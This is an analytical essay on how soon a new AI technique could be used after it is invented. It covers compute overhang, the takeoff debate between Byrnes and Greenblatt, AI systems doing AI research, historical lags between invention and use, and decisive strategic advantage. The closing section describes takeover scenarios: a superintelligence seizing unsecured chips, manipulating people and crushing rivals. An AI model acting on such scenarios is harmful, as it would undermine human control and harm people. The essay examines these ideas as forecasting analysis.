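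The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 was xAI's Colossus 2, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts. The same power would therefore run about 675,000 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, they would perform

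675,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations a second

Newer chips do more calculation per watt, so the true figure is probably higher. The table shows the size of several training runs divided by this speed.

| Training run | Operations | Time at 2.7 × 10²⁰ a second |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 2 milliseconds |
| Google's translation system, 2016 | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 26 seconds |
| GPT-4, 2022 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 21 hours |
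| A transformer with 100 trillion weights, trained on 30 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10²⁸ | 2 years |

The first two times only indicate the size of the jobs, which are too small to spread over so many chips. The last row tests Alexander's claim about brain-sized models. It combines Hinton's figure for the connections in a human brain with LeCun's upper figure for the text on the public internet, and assumes the model uses every weight for every token. The resulting two years is too long for a company that wants to try several designs. Alexander's claim therefore holds only if the new technique learns from fewer examples than a transformer, uses a small part of the network at a time, or has several data centres dedicated to it.

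A technique could also need far more computation than this, such as 10³⁰ operations, about 120 times what Colossus 2 could do in a year. If the compute used for leading models kept growing 4.1-fold a year, a developer would have to wait about three and a half years before it could finish the run in one year. If budgets stopped growing and compute per dollar rose by 30% a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the wait would be 18 years. A delay as long as deep learning's is therefore still possible, but only if the technique needs an extreme amount of compute and spending stops growing.

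Alexander's condition that a company be "willing to bet" also matters. By the late 2000s, several companies had enough computing power for AlexNet but used that power for other methods. Today's AI companies are richer and much more interested in neural networks, but they are using their chips to serve customers and improve LLMs. A new technique would have to look promising in small tests before any company gave it a large share of those chips.

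### The later the software, the more hardware awaits it

The argument is older than LLMs. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) begins with a forecast by several AI researchers. They expected computers more powerful than a human brain to become cheap within a few decades, and somebody to write the software for human-level AI within about two decades after that, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060.

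In his summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg accepted the first step but questioned the second. Since 1970, hardware had become a billion times more powerful and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but AI had not improved as dramatically. He suggested that progress in AI depended on rare insights and on experiments that had to be done in sequence, in which case 10,000 people probably could not do in one year what 1,000 could do in ten.

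He and Shulman then asked what would happen when the software arrived. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will use about as much computing power as its developers can afford, leaving little for additional copies. But if software is the limit, hardware will keep improving until the software arrives. If hardware is first good enough in year H, the software arrives in year S, and the available computing power grows by a factor of g each year, developers can run g^(S − H) times as many copies in year S as they could have run in year H.

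With g at 1.3, ten years of waiting gives 14 times as many copies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has recently grown much faster, about 3.3-fold a year. Five years at that rate would give about 390 times as many copies. That growth may not last, because new data centres need electricity, money and local consent. At least 20 American projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because residents opposed them.

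Shulman and Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for an AI transition that is both late and gradual. This makes the objection much less reassuring. Even if the missing technique is decades away, it would arrive in a world with far more computing power, and people would have less time to react once it worked.

Their evidence of slow progress dates from two years before AlexNet, which partly followed the pattern they described. Powerful enough machines had been available for years, and image recognition improved suddenly once the method and data came together. The weak point in their argument is the assumption that the first working software will be efficient enough to leave hardware to spare, since a crude first version could use up the whole overhang.

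### Byrnes's graphics card

Steven Byrnes expects the first version to be extremely efficient. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that training a human-level AI from scratch will require about one gaming graphics card and a thousandth of the compute that developers used to train LLMs in 2022. He thinks researchers will in practice use about ten H100s and finish a training run in a couple of weeks. At the speed assumed above, that run would take about 4.8 × 10²¹ operations, one four-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4. A data centre the size of Colossus 2 could do more than 60,000 such runs at once.

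He also expects that, once the new method first does something impressive that LLMs can't do, it will need very little further research to reach superintelligence. By superintelligence he means an AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He estimates that this research will take 0 to 30 person-years of work, spread over 0 to 2 years. At the low end, a single training run would pass both milestones. He says *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, assumes millions of person-years for the same progress.

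Byrnes's reason is that the two kinds of AI learn differently. LLMs get most of their abilities by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but gives them no obvious way to go beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to build up its own understanding. Children who grow up without a grammatical language can do this, as the creators of Nicaraguan Sign Language did. He argues that if an algorithm can reach human level without copying, more training should take it further. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and little more to become far better than any human.

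He also challenges people who expect a slow transition to name an obstacle that would let the method do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of one. If researchers did get stuck on a detail, they could consult the roughly 100,000 papers neuroscientists have written about the brain.

The two-year limit covers only the last part of the delay. Byrnes thinks most of the work comes before the method looks relevant, a period that includes the wait for the idea and most of the lag to a demonstration. His claim is compatible with a 25-year wait followed by a change that takes months.

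The compute estimate is the least supported part of his case. It depends on his opinions about which calculations the brain performs, and he declines to defend it in the essay. The research estimate depends on his belief that intelligence has a simple core. AlphaZero supports his case less than it seems to, because a board game has exact rules, a perfect simulation and an undisputed winner. An AI learning to run a company would have none of these.

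### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the essay's comments that a weaker version would come first. Researchers would not start with the most efficient form of the algorithm, so the first useful system would probably need a very large cluster. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. Developers could also combine the new method with LLMs, or first train it on a huge amount of human text, so that its abilities would develop from the existing trend.

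Greenblatt denies that a simple core implies quick development. A guide of about 30 pages could explain the core of modern LLMs, he says, but getting to today's models took many years of research. Chess and Go programs also took years to get from ordinary to champion level.

He puts numbers on AlphaZero's rise, measuring skill in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread in a population. A skilled player might be 2 standard deviations above the median player, and a program far beyond any human might be at 7.5. He estimates that AlphaZero needed between 30 and 300 times as much compute to cover that distance. For AI in general, he expects slower returns of about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute, at the stage when AI matches the best humans. If that rate applied to the entire distance, the increase would be

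10^((7.5 − 2) ÷ 1.2) ≈ 38,000-fold

Whether that takes days or many years depends on how much hardware the first skilled-human version needs. If it needs only ten H100s, as Byrnes expects, 38,000 times as many would be 380,000 H100s, and Colossus 2 alone could supply the equivalent. If it needs all of Colossus 2, existing hardware would not be enough, and the rest would have to come from better algorithms and new chips. Greenblatt accepts that scaling up could be fast if large data centres built for LLMs were available, so the main disagreement is about how inefficient the first version will be.

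Evolution provides some support for Greenblatt. It works through small changes, most of which survive only if they are useful, so the brain's algorithm probably has several parts, each of which helped before the later ones evolved. An AI with only some of those parts should therefore have some ability. But researchers may discover the parts in a different order than evolution did, and the AI may then not work until they add the last one.

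Greenblatt gives better reasons for expecting some warning than for expecting a long delay. Nothing in his reply suggests that decades would pass between a convincing demonstration and practical use.

### Techniques that do not fit the chips

The overhang shrinks if a new technique can't make good use of the chips in today's data centres. Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" in *The Hardware Lottery* for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. The losing ideas can look like failures, so researchers abandon them. She warns that specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to depart from established research directions.

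Today's AI chips are best at multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of what a transformer does. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies Hooker's warning to text diffusion, a method that repeatedly refines a whole passage instead of adding one token at a time. Text diffusion might prove better than today's LLMs in the long run, but could be neglected because chips don't run it efficiently.

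A technique that fits today's chips poorly could still be usable. If it could use only 1% of a chip's capacity instead of 40%, Colossus 2 would be equivalent to about 17,000 H100s used at 40%. It would still need only 34 days to do as much calculation as GPT-4's training required. A technique whose steps must run one after another would be a more serious problem. If training took 10¹⁵ such steps of a microsecond each, it would last 32 years, however many chips the developer owned. LSTM networks had a mild form of this problem, and transformers became dominant partly because they avoided it.

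Engineers can also change the chips. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers develop algorithms for new kinds of hardware before it is widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to build it. Google designed, built and installed its first specialised AI chip in about 15 months. A technique that had proved its value in small tests could probably attract money for new chips, and the delay would then be a few years. The hardware lottery is more dangerous to ideas at an earlier stage, when a slow first test can lead researchers to abandon them.

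### The computing power that inventors use

Researchers need compute to find better algorithms as well as to use them. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI measured how much compute went into developing 36 innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the operations in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips used, because some innovations require many chips but hardly any training. A new way of splitting a model across a cluster, for example, may need only a brief test on the full cluster.

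The experiments in the original transformer paper ran on one machine with eight chips and took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly six times Epoch AI's estimate for training the final model alone. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, which researchers could check without training a whole model.

Barnett then estimated that researchers could still have made about half of the innovations if they had been limited to the total compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s. But leaving out the innovations that needed almost no operations, the compute used in experiments grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), much faster than the price of calculation fell. If the trends continue to 2028, a typical innovation will use about 1,000 H100s and, if it needs training runs, about 10²⁴ operations.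 That is still a tenth to a hundredth of the operations developers used to train leading models in 2025.

These figures omit failed experiments, which papers rarely report, and the earlier research each innovation built on. But the totals are so small that even many failures would take little time on today's hardware. If the transformer had required a thousand unsuccessful attempts of equal size, the total would have been 4 × 10²² operations, or about two and a half minutes of Colossus 2's capacity. The rising trend may also overstate how much compute research requires, since people with more chips tend to run bigger experiments.

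Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. This is compatible with Barnett's result if companies use most of that compute to tune and check methods at full scale. In that case, a small group could find the next technique, but a large company would be more likely to prove that it works. Barnett's list isn't enough to test this explanation, because it covers only published changes to the initial training of LLMs, and most of those were refinements of the transformer.

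### AI systems as AI researchers

AI systems might shorten the next lag by doing some of the research themselves. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would set off a self-sustaining acceleration, in which better AI produces still better AI at an increasing rate without any additional people or chips. They multiply three quantities:

- the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, which they set at 1 because both appear to have roughly tripled each year
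- the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, written r
- the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), which they estimate at 6.5

Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1:

1 × r × 6.5 > 1, so r > 0.15

Each additional point on the index must therefore make research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or a 9% gain, which is below the threshold. To reach 15% a point, Claude would have had to make them about nine times as productive.

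Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain is probably further below the threshold. But the figure is an average over a period in which the benefit was rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. The calculation also treats better algorithms as a full substitute for compute, an assumption that fails if improvements depend on scale. AI can speed up research considerably without passing the threshold, which only determines whether progress would keep accelerating by itself.

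A shortage of compute for experiments could limit the gain. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a formula that economists use for two inputs that only partly replace each other. With equal weights for researchers and compute, and a moderate degree of dependence between them, it becomes

pace = (0.5 × researchers^(−0.2) + 0.5 × compute^(−0.2))^(−5)

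If the number of AI researchers grows without limit while compute stays fixed, the first term vanishes and the pace rises to 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's. Nobody knows whether −0.2 is the right exponent. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate how well one input replaces the other was inconclusive.

Anthropic published a more direct measure in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. The company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Such a rapid rise is significant even if the level is uncertain. But Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and Claude could lead a quarter of the work without having any of the ideas that matter most.

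Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on whole research questions. They gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have read the answers, and the researchers who wrote the papers judged the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the researchers rejected both of the papers the agents produced.

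Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may undervalue an approach that differs from their own. Developers have also released stronger models since the test. Even so, the test supports a distinction between carrying out research and deciding what would count as an answer, which Anthropic's percentage obscures.

### Refining a technique and finding one

AI agents have their clearest advantage where a computer can score each attempt. For instance, an agent asked to reduce the time needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance can try thousands of changes and keep those that help. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Researchers could compare each change with the previous best.

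A new fundamental technique usually lacks such a score, or does badly on it at first. Diffusion models produced less sharp images than rival methods for about five years after Sohl-Dickstein's paper. An agent that kept only changes that beat the current best would have discarded diffusion models in 2015. A new technique must now beat LLMs that have had years of tuning and billions of dollars of investment, so a better idea could look worse for a long time.

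Cunningham and colleagues make this point by distinguishing narrow from broad progress. AI might become very good at optimising algorithms but remain poor at the breakthroughs that would let a model learn efficiently in unfamiliar surroundings. They also describe how narrow progress could lead to broad progress. A system built to improve test scores might discover an algorithm that learns from few examples and keeps updating its weights after release, which are abilities many critics of LLMs think AI lacks.

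Byrnes expects much less help. He groups LLMs with programming libraries and Google, as useful tools that will not do the inventing. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues fits his view so far, but faster engineering could still help neglected ideas a great deal. If agents can build and test a proposal from an old paper in days, a researcher can try many proposals that nobody previously had time for. A person would still need to recognise a promising result, but would have far more results to look at.

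How much AI shortens the total delay depends on which stages it speeds up. Suppose that without AI the idea would take ten years to find, a demonstration another five, and practical use two more, for a total of 17 years. If AI made the last two stages five times as fast but didn't speed up the search for the idea, the total would be 11.4 years. If it also halved the search time, the total would be 6.4 years, including five spent finding the idea.

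## How long other technologies took from invention to use

Premise 4 extrapolates from a single case, deep learning. Economists have dated the invention and first use of many other technologies, and their figures show how unusual a wait of several decades is. Their averages range from about ten years to nearly fifty, mostly because they stop counting at different points. A product can go on sale ten years after its invention and take another thirty to reach most of its users.

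### From invention to first sale

Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, measured the gap between invention and first commercial operation for nine ways of making petrol from heavy oil. The gaps ranged from 5 to 24 years, with a median of 13. For comparison, he collected dates for 35 other products and processes, counting from the year somebody conceived each one in roughly its commercial form to its first sale or commercial use. Their average gap was 13.6 years, but the median was 8.

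| Product | Invention | First commercial use | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freon refrigerants | 1930 | 1931 | 1 |
| Streptomycin | 1939 | 1944 | 5 |
| Nylon | 1928 | 1939 | 11 |
| Whittle's jet engine | 1929 | 1943 | 14 |
| Television | 1919 | 1941 | 22 |
| Zipper | 1891 | 1918 | 27 |
| Mechanical cotton picker | 1889 | 1942 | 53 |
| Fluorescent lamp | 1859 | 1938 | 79 |

A few very long waits pull the average up. Only six of the 35 products took more than 20 years, but those six account for over half of all the years in the sample. Enos had reasoned that if bringing an invention to market takes many independent steps, each of random length, the total times should form a bell curve around the average. Real inventions may not fit this curve because some lack one essential thing, such as a material or a sponsor, and the other steps have to wait for it. Deep learning, for example, was held up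 by shortages of data and fast chips.

Enos called his choice of inventions "quite arbitrary". He dated the fluorescent lamp from the French physicist Edmond Becquerel's work in 1859, and leaving it out lowers the average by about two years.

A long gap between invention and use does not always mean that the work took long. In 1929 a consultant named W. W. Odell applied for a patent on running chemical reactions in a bed of powdered catalyst that behaves like a fluid. In 1936 Eugene Houdry's company brought the first catalytic process for making petrol into commercial use. Standard Oil of New Jersey and several other firms wanted a process that avoided Houdry's patents, and they developed one that used a fluid bed like Odell's. They did most of the development between 1938 and 1942, when the first plant opened. The 13-year gap therefore included about five years of intensive work, which began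 only after Houdry had shown that catalysts could make money.

### Where the years went

Frank Lynn's study of 20 major innovations divides the time between invention and sale into two periods. Incubation begins once someone has made the basic discovery and shown that the technology is feasible, and it ends when a developer recognises the commercial potential and commits money. Commercial development then lasts until the product goes on sale. Lynn did the study for the US National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which reported his averages in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966).

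| Period | Incubation | Commercial development | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| 1920–1944 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 1945–1964 | 9 | 5 | 14 |

Nearly all of the fall came from shorter incubation. Incubation averaged 12 years for federally funded innovations and 24 years for privately funded ones, while commercial development took seven years in both groups. Similarly, most of the variation in lags among the past decade's AI techniques came before anyone had shown them working well. AI companies now spend heavily on research, so an idea they notice should incubate faster than most of Lynn's innovations did.

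The downward trend is less certain than it looks in the table. The 20 innovations are split among three periods, so each average is based on only about seven. Commercial development of all 20 had begun by 1950, so the last row covers little more than the products that firms took up just after the Second World War, some of which may have benefited from wartime research.

Gaps of ten years or more were common in other studies of the time. The Commission also reported that the economist Edwin Mansfield found an average of about 14 years between invention and first commercial use in his sample. It then took another 1 to 15 years for half the firms in an industry to copy the innovation. *From Invention to Commercialization* (Klein, 1977) cites a count of 20 major chemical innovations of the twentieth century, more than half of which took at least ten years to go from conception to first use.

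### Energy technologies and consumer products

In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) measured how long 13 technologies took to go from the first laboratory test of a prototype to "widespread commercialisation". They defined this as 20% of the highest level of use on record. The median was 32 years. Flat-screen LCD televisions were the fastest, at 20 years, and cars were the slowest, at 69.

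The median time from laboratory to market was 18 years, as was the median time from market to widespread use. The two medians do not add up to 32 because a different technology is in the middle of each ranking. Ways of generating electricity took a median of 43 years altogether, compared with 27 for consumer products and other equipment that uses energy. One likely reason is that power stations last for decades, so their owners seldom need new ones.

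How long solar power took to reach use depends on what counts as use. Bell Laboratories made a practical silicon solar cell in 1954 and built a panel to power telephone lines in Georgia the following year. Gross and colleagues count only commercial units that supply the grid, and by that measure solar power entered the German market 37 years after Bell's cell. Neural networks had a similar gap between an early use, reading cheques in the 1990s, and recognising photographs in 2012.

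The newer products in the sample seem to have spread faster, but Gross and colleagues warn that their definition may exaggerate this. The definition depends on a product's peak number of users, so a product that is still growing appears to have become widespread earlier than it will once its growth is complete. Suppose a product has 10 million users today and will eventually have 50 million. Today it counts as having become widespread when it reached 2 million users, but once it has peaked, that date will move to when it reached 10 million.

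### The S-shaped curve

The classic study of diffusion is Zvi Griliches's 1957 paper on hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed that American farmers took up from the 1930s. In each state he studied, the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed rose slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approached a ceiling. He described this with the logistic curve:

Y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

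Y is the share at time t, K is the ceiling, b sets the speed and a shifts the curve earlier or later. The share grows fastest at t = −a/b, when it reaches half its ceiling. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 4.4/b years. Griliches estimated b at about 1 for Iowa, so farmers there took little more than four years. In Alabama b was about half as large, and the change began roughly a decade later.

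Much of Alabama's delay came from seed companies rather than farmers. Hybrid seed has to suit the local climate and soil, and the companies first bred varieties for the corn belt, where they could sell the most. Farmers elsewhere had to wait for varieties suited to their area.

The S shape has two common explanations. In "epidemic" models, people learn about a technology from those who already use it, so growth speeds up as users multiply and slows when few non-users are left. In "rank" models, firms that are larger or have more skilled workers can profit from the technology earlier, and the rest adopt it as it improves or gets cheaper. Both produce much the same curve, so the curve alone does not show which is right.

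### When technologies reach the average country

The logistic curve tracks the number of adopters but not how much each one uses the technology. A country with one telephone per village counts the same as a country with one in every home. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) therefore estimated adoption dates from the amount of use, for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

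Since good records of first adoption are rare, the method infers the date from the shape of each country's curve. In simplified form, the logarithm of use is

y = c + gt + h × ln(t − τ − D)

where τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The constant c captures how intensively the country uses the technology, and gt is a steady trend. The last term rises steeply just after adoption and then flattens. Between the first and second years after adoption, the logarithm in that term rises by 0.69, but between the tenth and eleventh it rises by only 0.10. A curve that is still bending sharply therefore indicates recent adoption.

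The lags vary widely. In a 2008 draft of the same paper, Comin and Hobijn reported an average lag of 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39. Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variance, and those between countries 18%.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extend the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. They report an average lag of 41 years. The table's last column gives the lag at the 10th percentile, meaning that only the fastest tenth of countries had a shorter lag.

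| Technology | Year of invention used | Average lag | Lag at the 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 1 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 19 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 12 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 39 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 1 |
| 2G mobile networks | 1991 | 8 | 4 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 | 2 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | −1 |

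The averages mostly measure how long a technology took to spread between countries. The average country in the sample got the telephone 51 years after its invention, but the earliest adopters had it within about a year. An average over dozens of countries is therefore nearly irrelevant to how soon the first country or company will use a new technology.

### Whether the lags are shrinking

Comin and Hobijn found that newer technologies spread faster, and that this trend held throughout the two centuries, starting long before computers. Fink and colleagues report that it has become much stronger. The lag falls by about 0.9% for each later year of invention among technologies invented before 1990, and by 5.7% among those invented after 1990.

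The figure for the period after 1990 comes from just three technologies, all generations of mobile network. The lag hardly changed between 2G and 3G, so most of the fall comes from 4G. Each generation could also use the previous one's customers, companies and sometimes masts. Only 12 of the 90 estimates behind the figure are for advanced economies.

The invention dates are not comparable either. Fink and colleagues date each mobile network from its commercial launch, such as 4G's in Norway in 2009, but they date solar power from a laboratory cell, so its lag includes years of research that the lag for 4G leaves out. Starting from solar power's commercial entry into the German grid would reduce its lag from 56 years to about 19. Starting from the first mobile phone in 1973 would raise the lag for 4G from 2 years to 38. Dating deep learning from the 1950s rather than 1986, as the objection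 does, is a similar choice.

The estimates are also imprecise. Only 57% of Fink and colleagues' 2,233 combinations of country and technology passed their tests for plausibility and precision. For 2G, only 23 of 110 countries passed. An estimate could count as plausible even if it put adoption up to ten years before the invention, which is why the table contains a negative lag. An average lag of two years is hard to take literally when the method allows errors of that size.

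These criticisms don't account for all of the acceleration. The ten technologies invented between 1950 and 1983, excluding the mobile networks, have a median lag of 14 years, compared with 48 years for the 13 invented between 1835 and 1912. However, as with the recent AI techniques, the later inventions look faster partly because the sample doesn't yet include those that will take many decades to spread.

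In advanced economies the lag has shrunk more slowly over the long run, by about 0.7% for each later year of invention, which halves it over a century. Extending that trend line to an invention of 2026 gives a lag of about ten years. But such lines are a poor basis for a forecast, even though they summarise the past well enough. The line for developing economies falls so steeply that it crosses the line for advanced economies around 1980, which would mean that poorer countries now adopt new technologies before rich ones do.

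### Why factories took decades to electrify

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, gives the best-known explanation of slow diffusion. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882. Electric motors worked well for most of the next four decades, but they still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and reached about half only around 1920.

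A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned shafts that ran the length of the building. Belts connected the shafts to the machines. Owners built factories several storeys high to keep the machines near the engine. All the shafts turned even if only a few machines were in use. The first owners to electrify usually replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept everything else, which saved little.

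The large gains came from giving each machine its own electric motor. Owners could then build single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work, and workers could stop one machine without affecting the rest. But this required a new building, engineers who knew how to design it and cheap power from the local utility. Owners had little reason to abandon steam-powered factories that still made money, so industries that were already building new plants electrified first. American manufacturing productivity rose sharply only in the 1920s.

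All of this delay came after the technology was in commercial use. It affects when a whole economy benefits, and solving every technical problem by 1890 would not have removed it.

### How fast AI is spreading

OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, about a tenth of the world's population, less than three years after its release. Generative AI also spread quickly between countries. According to Fink and colleagues, the United States accounted for more than 70% of the world's traffic to it at launch, but only about 25% a month later.

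Businesses have been slower to use AI. About 18% of firms used it in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, according to the US Census Bureau's survey, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis discusses in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

The two figures differ partly because they count different things. OpenAI's total covers users worldwide, including students and people asking for recipes. The Census figure counts American firms, most of them very small, and gives a hairdresser with two employees the same weight as a bank with 200,000. The manager who answers the survey may also be unaware that employees use a chatbot on their own initiative.

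The other reason is the one David described, that firms have to reorganize their work around a new technology. A person needs only a web browser to try ChatGPT and can stop at any time. A firm that wants AI to do part of its work has to connect it to company records, decide who checks the output and who is liable for mistakes, and redesign jobs around it. Many firms have so far added AI without reorganizing the work, as factories once replaced the steam engine but kept the shafts.

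The logistic curve gives a rough idea of the speed. If every firm eventually adopts AI, so that K is 100%, then b is the yearly change in the logarithm of the ratio of users to non-users:

ln(22/78) − ln(18/82) ≈ 0.25 in eight months, or about 0.38 a year

At this speed, half of American firms would be using AI by late 2029. Rounding in the two survey figures alone could move that date to anywhere from early 2029 to early 2031, and a curve drawn through two points could easily be wrong. The same calculation for factory electrification, which went from 5% in 1899 to 50% in 1919, gives a rate of about 0.15 a year, so AI is spreading about two and a half times as fast. This comparison overstates how fast AI is spreading relative to electrification, because a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for one small task, whereas David's figures measure the share of factory power that came from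 electric motors.

### The lag that matches the objection

Premise 4 concerns the years between publishing an idea and making it work. The averages of 41 and 45 years are closest to the delay predicted in the objection, but they measure the spread of technologies between countries. Electrification and the Census survey also concern spread, which matters to the objection only if a decisive advantage requires wide use. Enos and Lynn come much closer to measuring the interval in premise 4. Parloff and MIT Technology Review give dates for deep learning, so it can be compared with other technologies over similar intervals.

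| Interval | Other technologies | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| Conception to first commercial use (Enos) | Median of 8 years | 4 to 13 years, for reading cheques |
| Discovery to first sale (Lynn) | 14 to 37 years, depending on the period | 25 years, for speech recognition |
| Invention to widespread use (Gross and colleagues) | Median of 32 years | About 30 years, for speech recognition |

The comparison is loose, because deep learning is a general method and most of the other technologies are single products. Even so, deep learning's timeline looks fairly ordinary. It was slow to reach its most valuable uses, but found a first commercial use about as quickly as the typical product on Enos's list.

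Four of those 35 products took at least 26 years, the time from the backpropagation paper to AlexNet. If the list were representative, a published idea that will eventually work would have about a one in nine chance of taking at least that long. Enos chose the products because their dates were easy to find, so the true chance could be much higher or lower. His dates also start at the invention, so they leave out the time before anyone had the idea.

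## At which stage a technology gives a decisive advantage

Products usually reach their first commercial use many years before they are widely used, so the date of a decisive advantage depends on which stage gives a technology's owner power over everyone else. Some writers think one actor would gain that power as soon as it ran a powerful enough AI. Others think power comes from wide and skilled use across a whole economy.

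### Power from the first operation

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom compared the time an AI might take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it with the usual time gap between competing projects. If this rise takes days or weeks, the leading project will probably complete it before any rival begins its own. If it takes years, several projects are likely to be partway through at the same time, and none may be able to overpower the others.

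Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applies similar reasoning to states. Amadori and colleagues quote him as saying that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if AI research suddenly accelerated, because one side might have superhuman AI while the other's was still roughly human-level. He thinks the advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons. Amadori and colleagues mention that cyberattacks, for example, could disable a rival's means of retaliation.

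Steven Byrnes attributes the advantage to "free energy", meaning opportunities to gain power that nobody has yet taken. They include chips that nobody has hacked or secured, untried ways to make money, and people who are easy to manipulate. A superintelligent AI would find many opportunities where a person finds none. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes considers whether weaker AIs would use up these opportunities if they spread around the world for several years first. He thinks a superintelligence arriving later could still outbid or crush all of them. He doubts that more intermediate generations would prevent this, because at least one step between generations would still be large enough for the newest AI to overpower everything before it.

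The stage at which AI gives a decisive advantage depends on how many steps separate today's AI from the final one. Suppose the final AI is a thousand times as capable as today's on some measure of power. If it arrives in three equal steps, each generation is ten times as capable as the last, but with ten steps each is only about twice as capable. An AI with a twofold advantage might well lose to rivals running the previous generation on many more chips. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that very advanced AI might give a country a decisive advantage over one with today's AI, but not over one whose AI is only slightly behind.

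### Power from wide use

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the main historical case that the advantage comes from wide use. He argues that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through many parts of their economies (summarised in Wellisz 2024, *Tomorrow’s Electricity*). In an older theory, they rise by dominating a few new industries. In Ding's account of the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead because it spread new machine tools through more industries and had more engineers who could use them.

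Ding and Dafoe extend the theory to war in *Engines of Power* (2021). They define a general-purpose technology as one that keeps improving, has many different uses and brings its main benefits only when other technologies change to suit it. Engineers developed the essential electrical machines between 1871 and 1884, but electricity first played a notable part in a major war in 1914. By then armed forces used it for radio, searchlights, submarine motors and aiming guns, and more uses followed over the next 20 years. Electricity also made factories more productive, so they could make more weapons of every kind.

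Being first at one use of electricity brought Russia little lasting benefit. In 1904 it became the first country to use electronic countermeasures in combat, but its electrical industry was too weak to exploit the technology fully. According to Ding and Dafoe, Russia took until 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910. They reject the common view that general-purpose technologies spread easily enough for weaker armed forces to catch up soon.

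Ding's evidence is about which country leads, which is far less than a decisive advantage. The United States had the world's largest economy by 1900 but could not have defeated all the other great powers together. If AI follows the same pattern, it may never give anyone a decisive advantage, however widely it spreads.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a method from innovation, which turns it into products, and diffusion, which includes adopting the products and adapting to them. A review on the legal website Jotwell gives the example of a new LLM (an invention), a legal research tool built on it (an innovation) and law firms' adoption of that tool (diffusion). According to the review, they think most progress in generative AI has so far been invention.

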